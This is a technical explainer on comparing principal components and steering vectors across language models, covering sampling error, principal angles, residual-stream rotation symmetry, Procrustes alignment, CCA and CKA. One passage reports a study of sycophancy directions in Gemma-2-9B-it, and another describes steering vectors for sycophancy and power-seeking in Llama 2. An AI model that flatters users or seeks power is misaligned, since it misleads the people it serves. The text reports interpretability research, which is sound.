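How well this example applies to a real model depends mainly on the component's share of the variance. The strong direction in the example accounts for only 0.27% of the total, because the variance in the other 4,095 directions adds up. If PC1 accounted for 20%, l would be about 1,020, and two samples of 400 would have an expected absolute cosine of 0.99. Sampling error therefore affects weak components, such as PC5 or PC10, more than a dominant PC1. The formula is a rough guide, because real activations don't have equal variance in all the remaining directions. It also assumes that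 the inputs are independent. Ten thousand tokens from 50 documents may contain little more information about some directions than 50 independent inputs would.

### Comparing components as a set

If two components have merely swapped places, matching them before the comparison is enough. The researcher takes the first k components from each run, fills a k × k table with their absolute cosines, and pairs them one to one so that the total is as high as possible. For the datasets with variances of 5.1 and 5.0, this pairs PC1 with PC2 and gives two cosines of 1. (The chance level has to come from the same matching procedure.)

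Matching fails when the components have mixed. If the second run's components lie at 45° to the first's in the same plane, all four absolute cosines are 0.71 and no pairing is better than another. Principal angles show that the plane is still the same. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a line in one subspace and a line in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between lines perpendicular to the ones already used, up to k angles. If the columns of V and W are the k directions from each run, the singular values of VᵀW are the cosines of the principal angles. Chandak and Yun prove that these values don't depend on which perpendicular directions describe each subspace. In the 45° example, both cosines are 1.

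The average of the squared cosines is called the projector overlap, or subspace overlap, and its chance level is k/d. A researcher can compute it without finding the angles by summing the squared entries of VᵀW and dividing by k. A related measure is the squared length of one model's PC1 after projection onto another model's top k components. For a random direction, Chandak and Yun give the distribution of this squared length, which is a beta distribution also with mean k/d. For ten components, its standard deviation is 0.0011 in 4,096 dimensions but 0.15 in 20 dimensions, where a value of 0.7 would be unremarkable.

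The stability of a set of components depends on where the researcher cuts it off. Yu and colleagues' theorem also covers subspaces, and there the denominator contains only the gaps at the edges of the set. If the variances are 9, 5.1, 5.0 and 1, PC2 has an eigengap of 0.1, but the set of the first three components has a gap of 4. Cutting after the second component would reduce the set's gap to 0.1. Including too many components also lowers the score, because noise directions differ between samples. In the 400-input example, the overlap between the top-ten subspaces of two samples would be only about 0.02, since just one of the ten directions is real.

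Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, apply principal angles to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to play people who agree out of warmth, for social advantage or to avoid conflict, in 948 situations. From each activation they subtracted the activation for a neutral persona in the same situation, and they kept 50 principal directions for each kind of agreement. At layer 18, 17 of the principal angles between the warmth and conflict-avoidance directions had cosines above 0.9, and the mean cosine was 0.77. Between the social-advantage and conflict-avoidance directions, 8 angles had cosines above 0.9, and the mean was 0.68.

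Jain and colleagues prefer the count because they argue that rotation among components with similar variances can lower the mean cosine. Rotation matters only at the cutoff, where it can change which directions enter the top 50, because rotation within the 50-dimensional subspace changes neither measure. Changes at the cutoff mostly affect the larger angles, to which the count is less sensitive, so the count is still a reasonable choice. The shared neutral activations in all three sets of differences are a bigger concern. Any variation peculiar to the neutral persona enters all three subspaces and makes them look more alike, so the difference between 17 and 8 is safer evidence than either number alone.

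*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* reports only the smallest principal angle and interprets a high cosine as a close match between the leading directions of variability. A high cosine doesn't establish such a match, because it doesn't depend on how much variance lies along the matching direction. Suppose the first four components of one network are all perpendicular to those of another, and the networks share only the fifth and weakest component. The cosine of the smallest angle is then 1, while the subspace overlap is 0.2. Reporting all the angles, or at least the overlap alongside the smallest angle, avoids this problem.

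### Replicate agreement

No fixed value counts as high for any of these measures. The most useful benchmark is replicate agreement, the score a researcher gets by repeating the whole measurement on the same model with new inputs. In the 400-input example, replicate agreement is 0.44, so an absolute cosine of 0.44 between two different models would not be evidence that they differ. If replicate agreement were 0.98, the same 0.44 would be strong evidence of a difference.

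The simplest check of whether a principal component is stable is to run the same code twice on the same data. bamdad reports in *Two bugs in repeng* that repeng, a library for making steering vectors, failed this check. For wide models, its PCA routine used a randomized solver without a fixed seed. Strong concepts gave nearly the same direction each time, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs ranged from 0.52 to 0.90. A small eigengap is a likely reason, because randomized solvers approximate the leading directions from random projections, which works less well when the singular values are close together. Switching to the full, exact solver fixed the problem. A researcher comparing two models with the original code could have mistaken this variation between runs for a difference between the models.

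A bootstrap tests how much a component depends on the choice of inputs. The researcher draws n rows with replacement from the n-row dataset, repeats PCA, and records the absolute cosine between the new component and the original. After a few hundred repetitions, a wide spread of cosines reveals near-equal variances or a weak component. The average cosine overstates how closely components from independent samples would agree, because each resampled dataset contains about 63% of the original rows and both components therefore fit some of the same noise.

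Splitting the inputs into separate halves avoids this overlap but leaves fewer inputs in each half. In the example, splitting the 400 inputs into halves of 200 lowers the expected absolute cosine from 0.44 to 0.26. Chandak and Yun prove that an equal split is best, and that splitting raises the minimum detectable l from √g to √(2g), here from 3.2 to 4.5. A component with l = 4 would therefore be detectable in the full sample but not from the agreement between halves.

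Comparing split halves of the data can also reveal that a direction has little to do with its label. bamdad built pairs from one fixed prompt about a concept and a varying list of unrelated words, then ran PCA on the differences. As in the earlier example of paired differences, centring removed the concept, so PC1 followed the variation among the unrelated words. The split-half stability of PC1 was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 for a difference of means on the same data.

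Replicates also make it possible to estimate what the cosine would be without sampling noise. If the replicate agreements of models A and B are r_A and r_B, the model with one strong direction gives

true absolute cosine ≈ observed absolute cosine / √(r_A r_B)

With replicate agreements of 0.44 and 0.90 and an observed value of 0.50, the corrected estimate is 0.79. Psychologists make the same correction for correlations between unreliable tests. The correction becomes unstable when the replicate agreements are low, and it doesn't apply if components have swapped or mixed.

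In finance, researchers use theory to calculate the benchmark. *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (2016) derives the expected overlap between eigenvectors from two separate periods when the true covariance matrix has not changed. Riabov, Tikhonov and Bouchaud (2025), in *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods*, extend the result to periods that share some days. They tested it on 300 US stocks from 2004 to 2013. Artificial returns from a fixed correlation matrix matched the prediction well, except at the largest eigenvalues, while real returns departed further from it as the periods shared fewer days. Riabov and colleagues attribute this departure to real change in the market, but warn that extreme returns in a finite sample can produce a similar effect. Because the prediction fits poorly at the largest eigenvalues,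 anyone interested in PC1 has reason to measure replicate agreement directly.

The correction and the benchmark both assume that the two runs have independent errors. When researchers give two models the same inputs, the models' errors can be correlated. In the extreme case, two identical copies of a model given the same 400 inputs have PC1s with an absolute cosine of exactly 1, even though both are 48° from the true PC1. Researchers need fresh inputs to test whether the shared direction reflects more than sampling error.

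## Why independently trained models do not share coordinates

Two independently trained models can arrange the same inputs identically and still have PC1s with a cosine near zero, because each model has its own coordinates. Fresh inputs and larger samples reduce sampling error, but they do not make the coordinates match, so the cosine stays near zero.

### Rotating one model or both

Cosine similarity has a reputation for being unaffected by rotation, which is true only if both vectors rotate together. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, one for which RRᵀ = I. It rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and keeps all lengths and angles. If it acts on both a and b, then

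(Rᵀa) · (Rᵀb) = aᵀRRᵀb = a · b

If it acts on b alone, a · (Rᵀb) can take any value from −1 to 1 when a and b have length 1.

Now suppose two models process the same inputs, and the second model's centred activations are Y = XR, a rotated copy of the first model's. The covariance matrix of Y is RᵀCR. For any principal direction v of the first model, with Cv = λv,

(RᵀCR)(Rᵀv) = RᵀCv = λ(Rᵀv)

So the second model has the same eigenvalues, and each direction v becomes Rᵀv. The scores are also the same, because Y(Rᵀv) = XRRᵀv = Xv. But the cosine between v and Rᵀv depends on the rotation R.

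In the table, model B's activations are those of the earlier four-input example turned by 90°, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| Input | Model A | Model B | Score on PC1 in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | 2.83 |
| 2 | (−2, −2) | (2, −2) | −2.83 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 |

Both models have eigenvalues of 4 and 1. PC1 is (0.71, 0.71) in model A and (−0.71, 0.71) in model B, so the cosine is 0 even though the structure is identical. Matching components by absolute cosine makes things worse because it pairs A's PC1 with B's PC2, which have a cosine of 1, even though inputs 1 and 2 have large scores on A's PC1 and zero scores on B's PC2.

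Principal angles don't solve the problem either. They don't change when the basis inside each subspace is rotated, but rotating one model's whole space moves the subspace itself. After a random rotation, the absolute cosine between the two PC1s and the overlap between the top-ten subspaces both fall to chance levels on average.

### Rotating a transformer without changing its output

A transformer's residual stream allows exactly this kind of rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove it for models that use RMSNorm, an operation that divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. With the activation x written as a row, the steps are:

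1. Multiply the embedding matrix by R, so that each token enters the stream as xR instead of x.
2. Apply RMSNorm as usual before each block reads the stream. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the result is norm(x)R.
3. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with RᵀW. The block receives norm(x)RRᵀW = norm(x)W, the same numbers as before, so its attention patterns and neurons don't change.
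4. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with WR, and rotate any bias it adds. The block now adds zR where it used to add z, and the stream becomes xR + zR = (x + z)R.
5. Replace the final output matrix W with RᵀW. The rotation cancels, and the model gives the same probabilities for the next token.

In most models, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the gains block the cancellation in step 3 unless they are all equal. Multiplying the rows of each reading matrix by the gains in advance and then setting the gains to 1 solves this without changing the stream or the output. LayerNorm, used in many older models, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the writing matrices. This alters the stream slightly by removing its component along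 (1, 1, …, 1), which never reached the reading matrices.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million parameters, whose normalization had a single gain for all coordinates. The rotations changed the loss far less than retraining with a different random seed did.

Ashkboos and colleagues use the symmetry to compress models. They rotate the activations at each block onto their own principal directions and delete the coordinates with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks. Rotations can also produce any cosine between the PC1s of two unrelated models of equal width. For example, rotating each model so that PC1 at a chosen layer becomes the first coordinate axis makes the cosine 1 without changing either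 model's output.

### Where individual coordinates matter

The argument applies to the residual stream but not to the neurons inside the multi-layer perceptrons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so mixing neurons by rotation would change what the network computes. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list the transformations that each part of a transformer can undergo without changing what the network computes: reordering for typical neurons, orthogonal maps for the residual stream, and any invertible map inside the matrix products that make up an attention head. A neuron's activation can therefore have a meaning of its own, but its index is arbitrary. Neuron 17 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, so the neurons must also be matched before comparing PC1s of their activations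 with cosine similarity.

Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to align independently trained GPT-2 models. After alignment, the loss rose little or not at all along a straight line from one model's weights to the other's, a result that reordering alone often fails to achieve. Part of the difference between such models' weights therefore comes from mismatched coordinates.

Training can also favour individual coordinates, even though the finished network doesn't need them. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, scales the update to each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that this breaks rotational symmetry, because squaring each coordinate of a gradient and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. The only rotations or reflections that preserve Adam's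 behaviour are those that reorder coordinates or change their signs. Singh started pairs of transformers that computed the same function but had rotated coordinates inside each attention head. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

This preference shows up in the residual stream as outlier coordinates. If coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all d of them, with about 1/√d of its size in each. Elhage and colleagues instead found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had values above 6, and other researchers have found coordinates up to 20 times larger than the rest. Elhage's group measured the effect with kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution.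 It was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Replacing LayerNorm with an operation that ignores rotation didn't remove the outliers. The model didn't need them either, since it trained equally well when Elhage and colleagues placed fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. By elimination, they suspected that Adam caused the outliers, but they didn't claim to have proved it. *S2D* (2026) cites later experiments that support this suspicion, in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 in models trained with Adam but stayed much lower in those trained with plain gradient descent.

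Outliers matter for PCA because variance grows with the square of size. If one coordinate has a standard deviation 20 times that of each of 1,279 others, it accounts for 24% of the total variance, and PC1 will lie close to its axis.

Outlier coordinates don't make two independently trained models comparable. Random initialization and Adam both treat all coordinates alike, so chance determines which ones become outliers. In a model with RMSNorm and random initial weights, every reordering and sign change of the final coordinates is equally likely. The squared cosine between two models' PC1s therefore averages 1/d, as it would under a random rotation, but the spread around that average differs. If each PC1 were a single outlier axis, the absolute cosine would be 1 with probability 1/d and 0 otherwise.

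The preference for individual coordinates may be weaker in some newer models because they were trained with Muon, which Singh shows does respect rotations. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) found that, among 28 leading language models, every developer who disclosed an optimizer had used a variant of Adam or of Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon. Developers who use Muon still train some parameters, such as biases, with AdamW, so some of the preference could survive.

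Two models can behave identically even if they have different widths, which leaves the cosine between their PC1s undefined. Theus and colleagues show that a rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 can map a narrow model's residual stream into a wider one without changing the model's function. Padding the narrower model's PC1 with zeros would make the cosine computable, but its value would depend on where the zeros went.

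### An experiment with toy models and Pythia

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether separately trained transformers differ by a rotation. The smaller models had two layers, a width of 64 and about 104,000 parameters, and learned to track nested brackets of three types. Five of them shared frozen input and output weights, and another five were fully independent. The larger models were nine public versions of the language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random seed, with six layers and a width of 512.

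The test used sparse autoencoders, small networks that reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder determines which dictionary entries, called features, are active, and the decoder stores one direction per feature. McCann trained an autoencoder on one model's activations and applied it to another's. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse.

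McCann then used Procrustes alignment, which fits an orthogonal matrix R to bring the second model's activations as close as possible to the first's on the same inputs, and applied the autoencoder again. The distance of R from the identity matrix is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. For a random rotation in d dimensions, it is about √(2d).

| Comparison | Explained variance before rotation | After rotation | Distance of R from I | Distance for a random rotation |
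|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models with shared input and output weights | Negative at every internal site | 0.976 to 0.990 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 |
| Independent toy models | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 31.99 on average | 32.00 |
| Pythia-70m, two checkpoints of one run | −0.86 | 0.73 | 16.81 | 32.00 |

McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The failures before rotation are good evidence that the coordinates differ, but these numbers are not enough to show that the rotation is uniformly random or that the features are otherwise the same.

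### How much the distance reveals

The squared distance of an orthogonal matrix from the identity is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. So the distance contains no information about R except its trace. A distance of 31.99 means a trace of about 0.3, or an average diagonal entry of 0.0006. McCann separately reports that the average cosine of the rotation angles is 0.0006, but this is the same fact, because those cosines add up to the trace.

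A matrix can have a trace near zero and still have a lot of structure. For example, the matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last to the first, has a trace of 0, so for a width of 512 its distance from the identity is exactly 32. McCann's second test compares the angles of R's eigenvalues with those of random rotations and finds no difference (p = 1.000). The shift matrix would also pass that test, because its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle.

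McCann checks for reorderings of the coordinates and finds that the nearest is 29.6 from R, which McCann attributes to searching through many candidates. But for a random rotation, even choosing the largest entry in every row would reduce the distance only to about 29.8. The fitted matrices may therefore be slightly closer to reorderings than random ones are, as they would be if a few outlier coordinates matched up. If the search also allowed sign changes, the limit for a random rotation would be about 29.6, and the difference would mostly disappear.

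For principal components, a bigger limitation is that the distance weights all 512 dimensions equally, and PC1 is only one of them. If two models shared PC1 exactly and differed by a random rotation in every other direction, the expected distance would be about 31.97. Individual pairs in McCann's data mostly range from 31.94 to 32.03, so one shared direction in one pair would be undetectable. Twenty shared directions would lower the distance to 31.37, which the data rule out. McCann doesn't report the cosines between the models' principal components, which would be a more direct test.

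The Procrustes fit also gives little information about directions with low variance. It minimizes the total squared error, and those directions contribute almost nothing to that error, so noise largely determines how R maps them. If most of the 512 directions have little variance, much of R will look random regardless of how the models are related.

### What a high reconstruction score requires

McCann fitted each rotation on a single batch of activations and does not describe testing it on a separate batch. This is a weakness, but it probably does not invalidate the results. For Pythia, the autoencoders' training and evaluation data consisted of 256 sequences of 256 tokens. If the fit used all 65,536 tokens, and the activations were unrelated noise with equal variance in every direction, the best rotation would produce an apparent correlation of only about 0.08. Repeated text and dependence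 between neighbouring tokens would raise that figure somewhat.

One of McCann's controls reveals a more serious problem. The autoencoder explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the toy model's activations. It therefore reconstructs almost anything whose variance lies in the right directions, and a rotation can score well by aligning the directions of high variance, even if it puts individual inputs in the wrong places. In the toy models with shared input and output weights, the rotation restored explained variance to between 0.976 and 0.990, which is only slightly better than the noise. Fitting the rotation to mismatched inputs would have been a useful control.

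The same control makes the low scores before rotation more informative. Correct covariance is nearly enough for a high score, so a negative score suggests that the two models' activations vary along different directions. This supports the main point about PC1 even if the rotation is not uniformly random.

A stricter test is whether features respond to the same tokens. McCann ran both models' activations through one autoencoder and correlated each feature's strength in one model with its strength in the other across tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation recovers real shared structure, since matching covariance alone would not make features respond to the same tokens. But even after rotation, only 15% to 51% of features had correlations above 0.5.

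### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann also compared the autoencoders' decoder directions without rotation. At the intermediate layers of Pythia, at least 99% of features matched a feature in another model's autoencoder with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

That is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If the second model's feature directions were rotated copies of the first's, each would be a random direction relative to the first dictionary. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, its best match would have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann suggests that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a decoder has to rebuild activations in its own model's coordinates, so its directions should rotate too.

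The cosines may be high because every autoencoder started from the same random weights. A feature that never activates receives no training signal and keeps its initial direction, and with only 65,536 tokens of training data, other features may not have moved far from theirs. McCann doesn't explain the high cosines or state how the autoencoders were initialized, so this is a guess. Comparing each decoder with its own starting weights would show whether it is right.

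The 99% figure is even more surprising given research on autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders for the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in random seed. This result may depend on the type of autoencoder, however. A blog post by EleutherAI cites earlier work in which the type that McCann used was quite stable across seeds.

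In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) assume that each model learns its own basis. They pair features by how similarly they activate on the same tokens, then compare the paired sets with measures that ignore rotation. This also lets them compare Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, even though their widths differ (512 and 768). McCann presents decoder cosine as the standard measure of shared features and mistakenly lists this paper among those that rely on it.

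### Steering vectors from another model

If coordinates differ, a steering vector from one model should not work in another. McCann built difference-of-means vectors in one toy model and added them unchanged to the others that shared its input and output weights. A vector for bracket depth worked about as well as in its original model, which makes sense because the shared output weights fixed that direction. A vector for suppressing the model's "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength in the other models. A third, for closing brackets, had no effect in its original model at low strength but reduced accuracy by 0.183 in the others.

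McCann tried vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in Pythia, whose models share no weights. All three changed the other models' outputs more than the original model's, by factors of 1.8 to 10. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and attributes it to the rotation.

The word is misleading because the factors compare Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much the output probabilities change and have no sign, so they can't show that a vector pushed a model the opposite way. A random rotation would turn the vector to roughly 90° from the corresponding direction in the other model, whereas a reversal would require 180°. One might expect any sizeable vector added in an arbitrary direction to change the output a lot.

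In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model. McCann predicts that the rotation will improve steering, but neither the post nor the paper reports a test of this.

### Models with a common ancestor

The two Pythia checkpoints in the table come from steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one training run. Their distance of 16.81, which McCann describes as about half the orthogonal group, is a poor guide to how well their coordinates agree. By the trace formula, the average diagonal entry of R is 0.72, so a randomly chosen direction and its rotated copy would have an expected cosine of 0.72, or an angle of about 44°. Between separate seeds, the expected cosine is close to zero. Noise in the low-variance directions would lower the trace, so the real agreement could be higher. McCann calls this the most dubious part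 of the experiment, since it covers one layer and one pair of checkpoints, but the result suggests that coordinates can drift far within a run while remaining recognizable.

Fine-tuning usually involves much less training, so there is less room for drift. McCann cites 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders transferred between base and chat models with only light further training. The same kind of transfer failed completely between independent seeds until McCann applied the rotation. Runs that start from the same random weights also begin with shared coordinates, even if they learn from different data, so anyone comparing "separately trained" models has to check whether the seeds differed.

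An early informal experiment in 2023 compared Llama 2 with its chat version in this way. The experimenter used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and power-seeking. In each model, the vector for a behaviour was the difference in mean activation between answers that showed it and answers that did not. The cosine between the two models' vectors began near 1 in the early layers and fell about halfway towards its minimum. For some behaviours it then rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11, far above the chance level for unrelated directions.

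A common ancestor makes the cosine between two models' principal components meaningful, but can also inflate it. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's outlier coordinates. If one of these dominates PC1 in both models, the absolute cosine between the two PC1s will be close to 1 even if fine-tuning has rearranged everything else. The PCA plots from the Llama 2 experiment originally used activations without rescaling. After a reader pointed this out, the experimenter rescaled the activations, which changed the shape of the plots but not the broad pattern.

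## Ways to compare components without shared coordinates

A researcher can compare two models that have different coordinates by giving both the same inputs in the same order. Row 17 of each activation matrix then describes the same input, even if the columns mean different things. The methods below all need matching rows, but they differ in how freely they let one model's activations be rotated or stretched to fit the other's.

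The four-input example serves again to try them out. Model A is unchanged and model B is new.

| Input | Model A | Model B | PC1 score in A | PC1 score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (−2.2, 1) | 2.83 | 2.26 |
| 2 | (−2, −2) | (2.2, −1) | −2.83 | −2.26 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (−0.4, 2) | 0 | 1.70 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | (0.4, −2) | 0 | −1.70 |

Models A and B both have eigenvalues of 4 and 1. PC1 is (0.71, 0.71) in A and (−0.71, 0.71) in B, so the direct cosine between the two PC1s is 0.

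### Correlating scores

The simplest method is to run PCA on each model separately, project each model's activations onto its own PC1, and correlate the two sets of scores. Centred scores divided by their length are a column of U in the singular value decomposition, so the correlation is the dot product of the two models' unit score vectors. In the example, this correlation is 0.8. Each vector has one entry per input, so the models can have different widths. Lu and colleagues compared role scores in Gemma, Qwen and Llama this way.

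The sign of the correlation is still arbitrary, and its absolute value has the same chance level as an absolute cosine in n − 1 dimensions, where n is the number of inputs. With 400 inputs, two unrelated score vectors have an average absolute correlation of 0.04. With four inputs, the average is 0.5 and one unrelated pair in five exceeds 0.8, so the value in the example would not be evidence of similarity in a real study.

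Small samples do less damage to scores than to directions. In the earlier example with 400 inputs, a width of 4,096 and one strong direction (l = 10), the sample PC1 had an absolute cosine of only 0.67 with the true direction. The corresponding formula for the squared correlation between the sample scores and the inputs' true positions is

(1 − g/l²) / (1 + 1/l)

where g is again the width divided by the number of inputs. This gives a correlation of 0.90. If two models contained exactly the same strong component plus independent noise, their PC1 scores would have an expected correlation of about 0.82. The errors in a direction accumulate over 4,095 other coordinates, whereas the errors in the scores have only 400 entries to accumulate over.

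A score correlation does not depend on how much variance each component explains, so it can be 1 even when PC1 explains 80% of the variance in one model and 5% in the other. It can also be high for an uninteresting reason, such as both components tracking text length. Swapped or mixed components cause the same problem as before, so it helps to look at the full table of correlations between the first k components of each model.

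If the models can't process the same inputs, a researcher can correlate each model's component scores with outside labels, as Musil did with parts of speech. In the encoder of a translation model, PC1 separated verbs from nouns. In word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, they separated only along the third to fifth components. Yet a small classifier predicted part of speech from the word2vec vectors with 95% accuracy, about as well as from the translation models. A model can therefore contain information that its leading components don't reflect.

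### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment is the method McCann used to rotate one model's activations onto another's. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices of two models with the same width, the orthogonal matrix R has to minimize the squared error

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

The first two terms don't depend on R, because R preserves lengths, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. The solution takes three steps:

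1. Multiply the matrices to get XᵀY, which has one row and one column per coordinate.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition, XᵀY = PΣQᵀ.
3. Set R = PQᵀ.

Substituting the decomposition into the trace shows why this works. The trace becomes tr(Σ QᵀRᵀP), where QᵀRᵀP is orthogonal, so its diagonal entries are at most 1, and they all equal 1 when R = PQᵀ. A direction v in the first model then corresponds to Rᵀv in the second, and its cosine with the second model's direction w is vᵀRw.

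In the example, XᵀY has rows (−9.6, 8) and (−8, 0), and R is a rotation of 121°. After this rotation, the two models' PC1s have a cosine similarity of 0.86. The remaining squared error is 2.7, compared with a total sum of squares of 20 for model B's activations. The cosine similarity differs from the score correlation of 0.8 because R is a compromise between matching PC1 and matching PC2.

The cosine between aligned components can be badly misleading when one component dominates. Suppose models A and B each have two components, with singular values of 10 and 1. A's PC1 has a score correlation of 0.1 with both of B's components, and A's PC2 has correlations of −0.1 with B's PC1 and 0.1 with B's PC2. The two models have almost nothing in common. But the correlation between the PC1s enters XᵀY with a weight of 10 × 10, so it largely determines the rotation, and the aligned PC1s have a cosine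 of 0.98. The fit is worse than predicting the mean for every input, with 1.8 times the squared error. A report of an aligned cosine should therefore include the score correlation and the error of the fit.

### Canonical correlation and general linear maps

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows stretching as well as rotation. It finds the weighted sum of A's coordinates and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most highly across the inputs, then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The canonical correlations are the singular values of U_AᵀU_B, the table of correlations between all of A's components and all of B's. They are also the cosines of principal angles, this time between subspaces of the space of inputs, which both models share.

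In the example, the table of correlations has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Both singular values are 1, so CCA rates the models as identical. Each of A's score vectors is an exact linear combination of B's, and CCA ignores differences in variance, so a component with variance 1 counts as much as one with variance 4.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object that CCA gives the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones, although training depends on scale and large components tend to recur across training runs. To illustrate this recurrence, they coloured test images by their position on the first two components of one network. The colours stayed in order when they plotted the images on the first two components of another network, trained from a different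 random start.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" proves that CCA is useless when the width is at least as large as the number of inputs, because any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps then gives the same result for all full-rank activations. With 400 prompts and a width of 4,096, for example, the canonical correlations are all 1 even if one model's activations are pure noise.

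A common remedy, SVCCA, keeps only enough principal components to reach a chosen share of the variance and runs CCA on those. The score then depends on the cut-off. In the example, keeping 80% of the variance leaves one component per model and gives a score of 0.8, while keeping 81% leaves two and gives a score of 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, also lists a ridge version of CCA, which adds a penalty to stabilize the fit when coordinates are nearly redundant.

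Another option is ordinary linear regression, which predicts each of A's coordinates from all of B's. The score is the share of A's variance that the prediction explains. It depends on which model is the target, because it weights A's components by their variance but ignores the variance of B's. Regression also needs many more inputs than coordinates, or a strong penalty on large weights.

### CKA as a sum over pairs of components

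Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without fitting a map between them. For each model, it builds an n × n table of the dot products between every pair of centred activations. For model A this table is XXᵀ. Rotating A's coordinates by R leaves the table unchanged, because XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. CKA in its usual linear form is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables, each flattened into a vector. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA to the study of neural networks, note that it is equivalent to Tucker's congruence coefficient.

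The decomposition X = U S Vᵀ shows how CKA relates to principal components. Write uᵢ for the unit score vectors of A and λᵢ for its eigenvalues, and wⱼ and μⱼ for those of B. Then

XXᵀ = U S² Uᵀ = n Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

because the directions in V cancel. The dot product of the two unrolled tables is the trace of their product, and tr(uᵢuᵢᵀwⱼwⱼᵀ) is (uᵢ · wⱼ)². Dividing by the lengths of the two tables gives

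CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · wⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

So CKA adds up the squared score correlations of all pairs of components, weighting each pair by the product of its eigenvalues. Squaring removes the arbitrary signs. In the example, the sum is 16 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64 = 13.76, and the denominator is 17, so CKA is 0.81. The pair of PC1s contributes 10.24 of the 13.76.

CCA and regression turn out to be sums of the same squared correlations with different weights:

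| Measure | Weight on each squared score correlation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared) | 1/k for each pair, with k components per model | 1 |
| Regression of A on B | A's eigenvalue as a share of A's total variance | 1 |
| CKA | Product of the two eigenvalues, rescaled | 0.81 |

Because of these weights, a few large components can determine the value of CKA. Suppose each model has one component with variance 10 and twenty with variance 1, and only the two large components match. These account for a third of the variance in each model, but CKA is 100/120, or 0.83.

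Large components can also lower the CKA between networks that share structure. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two networks with the same k-dimensional structure, one of which also has strong random noise in many other dimensions. With P inputs, their CKA is then at most about √(k/P). For ten shared dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1.

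### Why unrelated data can look aligned

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random activations are almost perpendicular and have almost the same length. The table of dot products for 100 random activations is therefore close to a constant times the identity matrix. The table for a second set of 100 is nearly the same, so CKA is close to 1 even though the two sets are unrelated. Procrustes alignment has the same problem. If two models of equal width have equal tables, some rotation carries one set of activations exactly onto the other, so nearly equal tables guarantee a good fit. A general linear map has 4,096 adjustable numbers for each output coordinate, so it can match the other model's activations exactly on 100 inputs.

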